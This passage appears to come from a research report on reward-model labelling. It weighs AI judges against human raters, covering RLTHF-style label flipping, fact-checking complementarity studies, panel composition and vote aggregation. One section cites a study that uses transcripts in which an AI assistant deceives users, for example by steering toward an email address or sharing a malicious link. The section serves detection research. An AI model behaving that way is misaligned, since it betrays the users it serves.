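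Telling the judge to read clause 23 broadly or narrowly leaves its wording alone, but it can change labels as much as new wording can and is harder for the public to notice. He and colleagues tested 12 strategies for interpreting rules, and most reduced disagreement among the five models. For the equality rule, entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.55 bits when models treated anything the rule did not list as deliberately left out. For a rule about preferring human control, two strategies slightly increased disagreement.

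### Decided cases as precedents

Courts also clarify a rule without rewriting it, by applying it to one case after another. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that people who make rules are partly ignorant of future facts and partly undecided about their own aims. Both apply to the Polis participants. They could not foresee an answer that gives economists' views on rent control more space than tenants' views, and many had probably never considered whether they would call it balanced. People can decide that when they see the two answers.

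Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a way to make past decisions guide later ones:

1. A search finds past cases whose text resembles the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks which of them are similar enough to apply.
3. The decisions in those cases determine the new decision.

The tasks were removing comments from three Reddit communities and rating the toxicity of posts for two demographic groups. Decisions based on precedents were more accurate than decisions based on written guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people made them and by 21 to 33 points when language models did. The improvement was statistically significant in four of the five groups, but only when the precedents were binding, not when people could look at past cases and then decide freely.

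These large gains suggest that a few hundred human labels could improve thousands of a judge's labels. But no one has tried the method on comparisons under a clause, where finding the right precedents may be harder. For clause 23, a dispute about the minimum wage may be the best precedent for one about rent control, because both mix evidence with values. A search for similar text might return an answer about tenants' rights instead.

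If one rater's choice on a divisive comparison became a binding precedent, it would apply to every similar case. Several raters should therefore decide each precedent, and the project should record how they split. Even consistent precedents can support more than one rule, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that judges then turn to considerations such as justice or policy. A language model applying the precedents would choose between the rules based on whatever priorities its training gave it.

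Rewriting a clause is better when the original statements make its meaning clear and the merged wording obscures it. One rewrite can fix many labels with little work, and the drafters can check it against the statements. When the statements leave the meaning open, raters should decide cases first, because their decisions show how people apply the clause before anyone rewrites it. The drafters can then test a new version against those decisions. If a rewrite of clause 23 reverses decisions on which most raters agreed, it has changed the meaning, even if the judges agree closely when they apply it. The refinement method in Clifford and colleagues' study similarly rewrites doubtful principles using examples where they matched or contradicted people's choices.

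## Finding the judge's mistakes through a reward model

Precedents let a few human decisions settle many similar comparisons, but someone has to find the similar cases. A reward model connects them without a search because it fits one scoring rule to all of the judge's labels. Its scores therefore give little support to a label that goes against the pattern of the others, even though it was trained on that label. Such conflicts point to possible mistakes. If people correct some of them, a reward model retrained on the corrected labels may apply the corrections to comparisons that nobody has labelled.

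Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (ICML 2025) built a routing scheme on this idea in *RLTHF*, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. They report that accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points when people labelled 6 percent of the comparisons. But the human labels in their experiments came from an unusual source, so the result is limited evidence about real raters.

### The cycle

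1. A judge, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every comparison according to the project's written criteria.
2. The project trains a reward model on these labels.
3. For each comparison, it subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the answer that the judge chose. A large positive gap means that the reward model supports the label, and a negative gap means that it prefers the other answer. The project sorts all comparisons by this gap.
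4. It finds two sharp bends in the sorted curve. Labels above the upper bend, the "elbow", are mostly right. Below the lower bend, the "knee", many more are wrong.
5. It flips the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone. The cut-off, called the reflection point, is the elbow's gap with the sign reversed.
6. People label a batch of comparisons, starting at the reflection point.
7. The project builds a new training set. It includes each human label four times, keeps the judge's labels that the reward model supports, and drops the doubtful ones near the knee. It trains a new reward model on this set and returns to step 3.

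Suppose the elbow is at a gap of 3, which puts the reflection point at −3. The project flips a label with a gap of −4, sends one with a gap of −2.8 to a person, and keeps one with a gap of 5. A label just above the knee stays out of the next training set, but it can return in a later round after a new reward model scores it. The project drops the most labels in the first three rounds and fewer as the data gets cleaner.

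People also check a sample of under 0.1 percent of the labels that the first reward model supports most strongly. If they often disagree with the judge on these labels, the criteria in the prompt are rewritten.

To save human labels, the team ran the cycle on a random quarter of the data and used the last reward model to label the rest. One of the datasets, HH-RLHF, has 161,000 chat comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, so a quarter is about 40,000. Each round used about 1,600 human labels. The six rounds used 9,700 in total, which is 6 percent of the whole dataset but 24 percent of the quarter.

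### Results on chats and summaries

The second dataset, TL;DR, has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy here is how often a reward model prefers the answer that the reference label favours, on comparisons kept out of training:

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6% (HH-RLHF) or 7% (TL;DR) human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| New reward model, trained after RLTHF relabelled the full dataset | 91.8% | 89.6% |

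On HH-RLHF, each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much with this method as with random routing, so random routing must have gained only about one point. The method also made up for a weaker first judge. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR. With 10 percent human labels, it was 0.4 points behind on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points ahead on TL;DR.

The team then trained small assistants on the different sets of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each assistant's answers to about 4,000 prompts with those of a version that had received no preference training. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained assistant won:

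| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and randomly routed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Models trained on RLTHF's labels beat models trained on the full set of human labels, although RLTHF took its own human labels from that set. Xu and colleagues suggest that the method drops noisy human labels along with noisy AI ones. The lead is modest, and with 4,000 prompts, chance alone can move each figure by about 1.5 points in either direction. Another language model also judged which responses were better.

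### How 6 percent of the labels can add 15 points

Replacing the judge's labels with human ones could by itself have added at most 6 points on HH-RLHF. The rest of the gain must come from comparisons that no person labelled.

Suppose a judge wrongly prefers answers that end with a disclaimer, and this preference decides 10,000 labels. People correct 500 of them. If the next reward model learns that a disclaimer doesn't make an answer better, it can relabel the other 9,500 correctly. But the model also trains on those 9,500 wrong labels, which outnumber the corrections 19 to 1. Including each correction four times in the training data lowers the ratio to less than 5 to 1, and dropping doubtful labels lowers it further.

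The team tested this by switching off repetition and filtering together:

| Accuracy | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| After five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| After five rounds with human labels, but no repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| After five rounds of the full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

(These runs began with GPT-4o mini's labels. Their starting accuracy on HH-RLHF is about three points above what the earlier comparison implies for that judge, so the two sets of runs may not be directly comparable.)

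Without repetition and filtering, the human labels improved the reward model by less than one point, even though people had labelled 20 percent of the quarter after five rounds. Even if the team had picked those comparisons at random, human labels would have corrected about 5 percent of the quarter's labels. Counting corrected labels, as the earlier calculations for other routing schemes do, can therefore overstate what a reward model learns as well as understate it.

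Filtering probably matters more than repetition. When the team kept the filter but used each human label only once, accuracy rose more slowly at first but gained more in later rounds. With eight copies of each label, the reward model risked overfitting to the few comparisons people had labelled. Labelling in several rounds beat labelling everything at once by up to 4.2 points. The team saw no clear benefit from very small batches and recommends about two rounds.

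### Human labels that a reward model had already changed

The team collected no new human labels for these experiments. When the method sent a comparison to a "person", the team looked up the label in the public dataset. According to an appendix, the team had already trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped those that differed from the model's predictions. This changed 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR. The team used the altered datasets as ground truth in every experiment.

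Xu and colleagues explain this by noting that both datasets contain many mistakes by overworked annotators, which on the sorted curve are "intertwined with the hard-to-annotate samples" that the method sends to people. The method would therefore pick up and spread bad human labels, which they consider an unfair penalty. They follow a precedent in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which names incorrect and ambiguous preference pairs as a main obstacle to training reward models. When they checked whether flipping helped, an assistant trained on the flipped HH-RLHF labels won 55.7 percent of comparisons, against 51.0 percent with the original labels.

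The paper does not discuss how this choice affects its main results, so the following is inference. First, the simulated raters never make a mistake, because they always give the reference label. Real raters on this dataset, HH-RLHF, were far less consistent. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites agreement of about 63 percent between annotators. If every comparison had a correct answer and annotators erred independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 24.5 percent of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63), which is close to the share of labels that the team flipped. The match supports the team's view that the original labels are noisy, but a project that hires similar raters will also get labels with about this many errors.

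A reward model can also learn the target by construction, because after the flipping, every label in the training data agrees with the scores of a single reward model. RLTHF then trains another reward model, which only has to recover the first one's scoring rule. If some annotators had a good reason to depart from the general pattern, flipping erased their decisions, and according to the team, this happened among the comparisons that are hardest to label. The 91.8 percent accuracy also depends on this target. A reward model trained on the original labels disagreed with a quarter of them, even on its own training data.

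The "human labels only" row in the table of win rates also uses the flipped labels. With the original human labels, the win rate was 51.0 percent on HH-RLHF, 1.8 points higher than with GPT-4o's labels, and 59.4 percent on TL;DR, 0.2 points higher. Flipping therefore accounted for most of the measured advantage of human labels over GPT-4o's.

Flipping can still be a good way to clean data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding flipped pairs from a pool of 14 million discarded pairs raised its best reward model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. But flipping can improve the average while overwriting a minority of careful decisions. The 15 points are best treated as the gain when raters are flawless and the target is regular.

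### What rater errors would do

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, offer a way to estimate the cost of noise. They prove a result for training on *N*ₒ clean labels and *N*ₐ labels from a model that errs at random with probability ε:

shortfall with clean labels only / shortfall with both kinds ≥ √(1 + *N*ₐ(1 − 2ε)² / *N*ₒ)

The shortfall is how far the trained model falls below the best possible one. Multiplying the number of noisy labels by (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, gives the equivalent number of clean labels. At a 25 percent error rate, a label from either the judge or a person counts as a quarter of a clean label.

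Repeating human labels also multiplies the raters' mistakes. If raters get 700 of 1,000 routed cases right, the next training set contains 2,800 correct copies and 1,200 wrong ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a more selective method, which estimates how likely each comparison's label is to be wrong instead of assuming one error rate for the whole dataset. A project could use these estimates to decide which human labels to repeat. But the estimates depend partly on the reward model's own score gap, so the method may flag human labels as likely errors because they contradict the reward model, and those are the labels that routing is meant to collect.

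Galatolo and Beloucif tried to spread labels without flipping the originals first. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations for 500 labelled comparisons, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. It matched the original labels only 57 to 62 percent of the time on HH-RLHF, but more than 75 percent on another dataset, Nectar. They regard the annotators' 63 percent agreement as roughly the ceiling. Under the assumptions above, though, a perfect predictor would match about 75 percent of single labels, so there was probably room to improve. Their classifier is also much simpler than RLTHF's reward model and was trained on about a twentieth as many human labels, so flipping can't explain the whole gap between 62 and 90 percent.

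### A clause with few and irregular cases

RLTHF applies one set of criteria to every comparison, whereas the public constitution has 75 clauses. In the 2022 recipe, the reward model scores an answer without being given the clause that produced the label. Suppose clause 23 correctly favours a long, balanced answer, while most other clauses favour shorter ones. RLTHF would treat the label as a likely mistake because it conflicts with the general pattern. In an extreme case, it would flip the label without human review. A clause that supplies one label in 75 could lose most of its influence this way. To prevent this, a project would need to show the reward model the clause along with the answers, or train a separate reward model for each clause.

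Even then, a 6 percent budget provides only 144 human labels for a clause with 2,400 comparisons. That may be enough if the judge keeps making one simple mistake, such as counting the words on each side to decide whether an answer is balanced. It is probably too few if the right label depends on the details of each case, because the considerations that decide a rent-control comparison may not decide one about vaccines or a border dispute. Each correction then helps with a few similar comparisons at most, and the gain falls towards the share of cases that people labelled. Where the public is divided, applying one rater's label to similar comparisons carries the same risk as a binding precedent.

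If the judge consistently misreads a clause, the reward model learns the misreading as the rule and supports every label that follows it. These labels then end up at the trusted end of the curve, where the check covers less than 0.1 percent of the data. In a dataset the size of the 2022 one, that is at most two or three comparisons per clause.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a similar effect in classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok. When people labeled the training data, 2 to 14 percent of a classifier's errors had confidence above 0.9. The share was 11 to 30 percent with labels from one language model and 21 to 39 percent with labels from another. A model trained on a judge's labels can therefore repeat the judge's mistakes with high confidence, so reviewing its least confident decisions will find fewer of those mistakes.

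CoAct tries to catch such errors by also checking confident cases that look unlike any it has already verified. On mathematics and physics problems, it beat the strongest alternative by 4 to 8 points after four rounds. A model's confidence on those problems can be based on how often it reaches the same final answer, but cases under clause 23 have no final answer to count. Atypical cases may still be a good use of a few human labels, although a misreading that affects every case under a clause won't make any of them look atypical.

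The model that the reward model is trained from may also matter. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries, grouped by location and age. The activations for preferred and rejected answers had distinct centres in a model without alignment training, but this difference shrank or disappeared in the aligned version. RLTHF trains its reward model from an aligned version of Llama, which may make unusual public views harder to learn.

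### Tests with people's own labels

There appears to be no published replication of RLTHF in which people label the routed cases. A lack of data may be part of the reason, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data. Related methods also often use simulated raters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), on control tasks, uses a simulated rater that always prefers the higher-scoring option. The paper suggests that labels from a crowd may mix several kinds of preference that such methods struggle to capture.

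*Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest to RLTHF with real annotators. In each of eight rounds, it finds pairs that its reward model gets wrong or is unsure about and retrieves up to eight similar ones for each. Language models then label the retrieved pairs. In a test of one round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, and showing them similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9. Human annotation raised the score by 2.3 points. However, the annotators labelled randomly drawn pairs, so the test doesn't show whether routing would increase this gain.

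A second test undermines the assumption that raters are flawless. Annotators improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other models to help them.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, tested the selection of comparisons on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They warn that selection can bring out a bias that did not show in a random sample. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 10 points on political questions and underrates them by 10 points on technical ones. The errors cancel in an even mix, but if 80 percent of the selected comparisons are political, the judge overrates long answers by 6 points on average. RLTHF also changes the mix by dropping some comparisons and repeating others, so a judge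 that looked unbiased on a random sample may be biased on the resulting training set.

Du and colleagues' method estimates human preferences and the judge's bias together, and favours comparisons that help to distinguish the two. Across 17 judges, it cut a proxy for the loss in the trained model's quality by 29.1 percent compared with a design that ignored the bias. In its theoretical set-up, though, the method chooses comparisons for the judge to label while people label a separate sample, so it does not decide which comparisons go to people.

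The comparisons a judge gets wrong may not be the best ones for training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes two selection methods that favour pairs of answers with a large predicted difference in quality. With as little as one-sixth of the labelled data, the system matched or beat fixed datasets. A project could therefore gain less from spending its whole human budget on correcting hard labels than from adding clear comparisons.

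## Whether human raters decide the routed cases better

Routing improves the labels only if the raters are right more often than the judge on the routed cases (*h* > *j* in the accounting formula). Two studies measured both accuracy rates on the same items, and people beat the AI on the cases it was unsure about in only one of them.

### Fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot. A typical item was the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. The AI system split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the system's confidence. The reference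 label was the majority verdict of three specially trained raters.

On Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, 475 workers then rated the same sentences without help, about 5.5 workers per sentence. The team kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the workers' majority for the other 280 sentences:

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 routed sentences |
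|---|---|---|
| AI system | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of workers | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI system, with workers deciding the routed sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |

(An appendix gives 84.7 percent for the workers' majority on all sentences, without explaining the difference. Either way, the AI was better overall.)

The formula reproduces the combined result. The 280 sentences are 14.6 percent of the set, so it gives an accuracy of 0.877 + 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.893. If the team had sent the workers 280 random sentences, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.867, because the workers were less accurate than the AI on average. Raters can therefore improve on a judge that is more accurate overall, but only if the routing signal selects cases that they decide more accurately than the judge.

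The gain was expensive, since workers supplied about 1,540 ratings to produce about 30 more correct labels. At their average speed of 25 sentences an hour, each net correction took two hours of paid work, and probably more, because these sentences were harder than most.

Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences that they used to measure the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The exact choice wasn't critical, though, because every threshold in a range below 0.74 beat the AI alone. The routed share is a bigger obstacle for a project with a 5 percent budget, which could send people only about a third as many cases as Jain and colleagues did.

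### What the raters should see

The AI system's searches and reasoning might help raters even where its verdict is unreliable. To test this, the team gave different groups of workers different parts of its output, with a warning that it could be wrong. These are the scores of individual workers on the 280 routed sentences:

| Shown to the worker | All routed sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
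|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is not in the paper, but follows roughly from the other two in its row.)

Workers who saw the verdicts followed even the wrong ones, and this over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score had a similar effect, and a bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate work did not fix the problem. Only evidence without a verdict clearly raised accuracy. Workers who saw two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, did no better than workers without help.

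A larger group of workers, given search results and quotations, then rated the routed sentences. Their majority vote was correct on 84.5 percent of them, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3 percent. That is two points above the result with unassisted workers, but the assistance may not explain the whole gain. The assisted ratings came later, and people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some had more practice.

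A third round tested assisted and unassisted workers at the same time. By then, unassisted workers' individual accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Combined accuracy was 90.3 percent without help, 90.5 percent with search results and quotations, and 88.9 percent with the full output including confidence. The benefit of the evidence had shrunk from two points to 0.2, so practice may explain much of the earlier gain, as Jain and colleagues mention.

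For routed comparisons, the safest rule is to hide the judge's label from the raters, because raters who see a wrong label can be persuaded to accept it instead of correcting it. Supplying evidence is also harder under clause 23 than in fact-checking, where a quotation about algae either supports the claim or doesn't. Choosing which studies on rent control to show a rater requires a judgment about what counts as balanced.

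### A wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead researcher, found almost no gain from routing. It used 1,586 items from eight datasets. The items included web-search questions, long reading passages, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. About 420 Prolific workers supplied three to five answers per item.

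The team set its thresholds on 40 percent of the items and measured accuracy on the other 952, which avoids the weakness in the earlier study. The AI alone scored 68.9 percent, the workers' majority vote 49.9 percent, and the best combination 69.3 percent. The combination got four more answers right than the AI alone, three of them on web-search questions. An effect this small had only about a 5 percent chance of reaching statistical significance in this study, so the result doesn't rule out a slightly larger benefit.

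People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items, so even a perfect routing signal could have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone.

The team also looked at the items in each dataset on which the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test portion. Individual workers were right on 28.4 percent of these and the AI on 37.7 percent. The workers' majority is a fairer comparison, since the AI's answer also combined 20 attempts, but it was right on only 35.2 percent. Sending all of these items to people would have lowered accuracy slightly.

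Workers over-relied on the AI here as well. When they saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, their individual accuracy on these items rose to 38.3 percent. Most of that gain came from items the AI had right, where accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which could be due to chance. Only this second group matters for routing, because agreeing with a correct judge changes no labels.

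Xu and colleagues let participants consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Raters on real projects may consult AI tools whether or not the project allows it. If they ask a model that makes the same mistakes as the AI judge, the human label the project pays for is close to a second AI judgment.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that people started further behind in the later study. In the fact-checking study, the AI led the workers by 7 points overall but trailed them by 11 on the routed sentences, a swing of 18 points. In the later study, it led by 19 points overall and by 2.5 on the low-confidence items, a swing of 16.5. The shift in people's favour was similar in both studies, but in the later one it was too small to put them ahead. The match is only rough because the two teams selected their low-confidence items differently.

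Whether human raters do better also depends on the task. Fact-checkers can look things up, so they may be able to answer questions the AI gets wrong. On the 20 low-confidence web-search questions in the later study, the workers' majority got nine right and the AI got six, which fits the earlier result. Low confidence also identified 11 difficult items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but neither the workers' majority nor the AI got any of them right.

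On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence had a ranking score of about 0.5, so it was no help in identifying wrong answers. The AI was right on 14 of the 17 low-confidence transcripts, a higher share than on the deception transcripts as a whole. Yet people and the AI made rather different mistakes on these transcripts. In one dataset, people noticed when an assistant was steering the conversation towards someone's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest dividing such cases by type, which resembles routing by clause.

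Applying clause 23 is probably more like judging these transcripts than checking a sentence. Both require a rater to consider a whole answer or conversation, and looking up a single fact can't settle either. Human raters may therefore help with nuanced clauses, in cases that the judge's confidence doesn't identify. But this is an analogy based on a few dozen disagreements.

The transcripts also showed that breaking a hard case into smaller questions can leave out the one that matters. In another condition, the AI divided each item into subtasks and sent people the ones it was unsure about. For a gardening chat that involved a malicious link, it wrote ten questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. This method gave the wrong answer on all 17 low-confidence transcripts. A tool that split the rent-control answers into factual claims could similarly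 fail to check whether the answers were balanced.

Both AI systems are also noticeably weaker than current models. The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-5-mini was a small model even by 2025 standards. On factual questions, a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes for people to correct.

### When the public is the reference

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that moral questions may lack good reference labels. They also argue that questions about human preferences will always need people, because humans are "definitionally more accurate" than an AI on them. This is true of the whole public whose preferences are being studied, but a project asks only a few of its members.

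Suppose 60 percent of the public think answer A fits clause 23 better, and the reference label is the majority view. The majority of five randomly chosen people matches that label 68 percent of the time, and the majority of eleven about 75 percent. A judge that matched the label in three out of four such cases would be as accurate as eleven raters, so sending these cases to three or five people would make the labels less accurate.

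Nobody has measured how well judges predict the public's majority under a public clause. In Lail's experiment on sentence pairs, one model's forecast of how people would divide was about as informative as five human labels. If that held for nuanced clauses, the usual three raters per case would often predict the public's majority less accurately than the judge. A project should therefore check *h* > *j* for these clauses too, by having a large panel label a few dozen comparisons and scoring both the judge and small groups of raters against the panel's labels.

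### Whose answer counts

Whoever runs such a check must decide whether the panel should consist of hired crowdworkers, experts, the people who wrote the clause, or a representative sample of the public. These groups can give quite different answers.

The clearest evidence that experts and crowds differ comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 123 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 ratings per conversation. A trust-and-safety expert also labelled every conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the labels.

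The expert label and the crowd's majority differed on 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent, the expert saw a risk and the crowd did not, while the reverse happened in 4 percent. Random error would not be so one-sided, and hiring more raters from the same crowd would not close the gap. The crowd is right only 66 percent of the time if the expert label is treated as correct. If the crowd's majority is treated as correct instead, a judge that copied the experts perfectly would be wrong on a third of the conversations. Routing cases from that judge to the crowd would therefore make the labels worse under the first assumption and better under the second, and accuracy figures cannot show which assumption is right.

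Some projects screen raters for agreement with experts when they recruit. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, kept only outside annotators who agreed closely enough with expert labels. That makes sense for judging grammar or factual accuracy. When raters apply a public principle, the same test could remove people whose reading differs from the experts'. Agreement among the remaining raters would then be misleading, because the screening would have produced it.

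The choice of raters also affects the verdict. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate the toxicity of a comment. Users specify the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system selects annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities composed their own juries, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. The new juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments.

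That is close to the share of sentences sent to people in the fact-checking study. Changing which people decide can therefore affect about as many labels as choosing whether to use people at all. But the jurors are simulated, and the system can be wrong about how a real person would vote, so the simulation helps to explore how a panel's composition affects the labels but doesn't replace the panel.

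Keeping the judge's label is not a neutral default, because a language model's labels can be closer to those of some demographic groups than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared the moderation labels of language models with those of individual annotators. When the comparison used profiles of the models built from three other datasets, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. When the profiles were built from the same dataset as the annotators' labels, the closest group varied by model.

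Demographic differences between raters don't always appear. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly from the United States and Britain, chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. All the recorded demographic groups favoured actions that showed a given trait at similar rates. But groups with similar overall rates can still disagree on individual cases. For example, two groups could each choose the assertive action half the time, but in opposite scenarios.

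### Asking the authors or a representative panel

People who endorse a principle may not follow it when they see actual answers, even though those who wrote and voted on a clause seem to have the best claim to say what it means. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to each write a short constitution for how an AI should behave and rate the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. The same people then talked to language models, scored the answers and explained their choices.

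People's ratings of a quality's importance in the survey correlated only weakly with the importance they gave it when choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues warn that the conversation topics, the models or the task design may explain part of this. Participants also had no clause to apply when they judged the answers. Still, the result is a reason to ask the people who write a clause about pairs of answers as well as its wording. The dataset is still unusual in linking survey responses to choices, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, used it because few others have the features it needed.

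Participants in the survey gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little variation. The importance of an AI reflecting their values averaged 54, and the answers varied widely. People therefore probably agree on clauses about facts, but they may split into several groups over clauses that touch on values.

A representative panel avoids relying on a small group of authors. For the American and British parts of PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited panels meant to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific's smallest pool for such a sample was 300 people, which cost about £3,150 at £9 an hour and an average of 70 minutes each. The match was imperfect and left out political views, which matter most for a clause about political balance.

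A project can fix this with little extra work if the constitution came from an exercise such as Polis. Before raters label any comparisons, they can vote on a dozen of the original statements, which would place most of them in one of the opinion groups. The project can then invite equal numbers from each group, or weight the votes afterwards. In the polarised case described earlier, 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other prefer answer A. If 80 percent of the raters come from the first group, A gets 74 percent of the votes. Weighting the groups equally brings A's share back to 50 percent. Without this correction, the label would merely reflect who signed up, but the weighting does make the estimate less precise, with 100 raters counting for about as much as 64 split evenly between the groups.

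Experts still have a role under a public principle. In the rent-control comparison, economists or trained fact-checkers can establish whether answer B summarises the research correctly, but they have no special authority over whether a balanced answer should give the research more space than the tenants' case. It makes sense for experts to settle the facts first and for the panel to decide with those facts in view. Clause 26, on grounding in facts, may then not need a panel.

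### Turning split votes into labels

Once a panel has voted, the project has to turn the votes into something it can train on. The most common method is the majority vote. It needs few raters when people mostly agree and a great many when they don't. These are the numbers of randomly chosen raters that give a 90 percent chance of finding the public's majority:

| Division of the public | Raters needed |
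|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 5 |
| 70 to 30 | 9 |
| 60 to 40 | about 40 |
| 55 to 45 | about 160 |

A 5 percent budget on the 2022 data is about 9,100 labels. That is enough for 1,820 comparisons with five raters each, but only around 220 with 40 raters each. Aroyo and colleagues note that most projects use three to five raters and leave the ideal number as an open question.

Majority votes also exaggerate how much people agree. Suppose the public divides 60 to 40 in favor of answer A on many similar comparisons, and five raters vote on each. A will win about 68 percent of these votes, so a reward model that learns the average pattern will overestimate the support for A. With 40 raters per comparison, it would learn a division of about 90 to 10. Adding raters identifies the majority view more reliably but hides more of the minority. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on human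 disagreement in training data, cites evidence that training on combined labels rewards decisive choices as much where people disagree as where they agree.

The second method keeps the vote share as a soft label, such as 0.6 for A. When a reward model is trained in the usual way, this is equivalent to giving it six labels for A and four for B, each at a tenth of the weight. Errors in individual shares tend to cancel over many similar comparisons, so three or five raters per case can be enough for training. A share from so few raters is a poor basis for a verdict on a single case, because estimating the split on one comparison to within about 10 points takes close to 100 raters.

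A vote share shows how many raters disagreed but not who they were. Gordon and colleagues point out that someone who must make a decision usually needs to know both. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends publishing each annotator's labels separately, along with background information, so that others can reweight them. It also favours asking raters to rate each answer as well as choose between the two. Under clause 23, ratings would distinguish a rater who finds both answers balanced from one who finds neither balanced, though people use rating scales differently.

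The third method is to have the public vote on a rule for a recurring question, such as the one about equal space for both sides. A vote by 300 people measures overall support to within about 6 percentage points, and support within each of two equal-sized opinion groups to within about 8. The same 300 votes would cover only 60 comparisons at five raters each, so a vote on the rule is a better use of them if the question affects several hundred comparisons. People's choices can differ from their principles, so before voting, the panel should see a few pairs of answers that the rule would decide.

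A project can use these methods in sequence, starting with five raters per routed case, drawn equally from the opinion groups, and training on the vote shares. Five votes are too few to show much about a single case, but 40 comparisons that raise the same issue give 200 votes, which is enough to reveal a large difference between the groups. If one group keeps choosing the answer that gives each side equal space and the other keeps choosing the one that follows the evidence, more raters won't resolve the dispute, and the clause should go back to the public.

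## How far a small human budget can make up for a weak judge

Panels and second votes cost money, and a project might hope to save it by using a cheaper judge. The weak judge would label nearly everything, and people would correct its worst mistakes. This plan rests on four premises:

1. The judge's mistakes on nuanced clauses are few enough for the project to afford the corrections.
2. A routing signal can find those mistakes.
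3. People decide these cases better than the judge does.
4. The corrections change the trained model's behaviour on cases that no person has labelled.

### The sum for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a project has 10,000 comparisons, a judge that gets 70 percent of them right, and enough money for 500 human labels. The routing signal picks 500 comparisons on which the judge is guessing, so the judge gets half of them right, while the raters get 80 percent right. Replacing the judge's labels with the raters' adds 150 correct labels and raises overall accuracy from 70 to 71.5 percent. This is a tenth of the improvement the project would get from a judge that is right 85 percent of the time.

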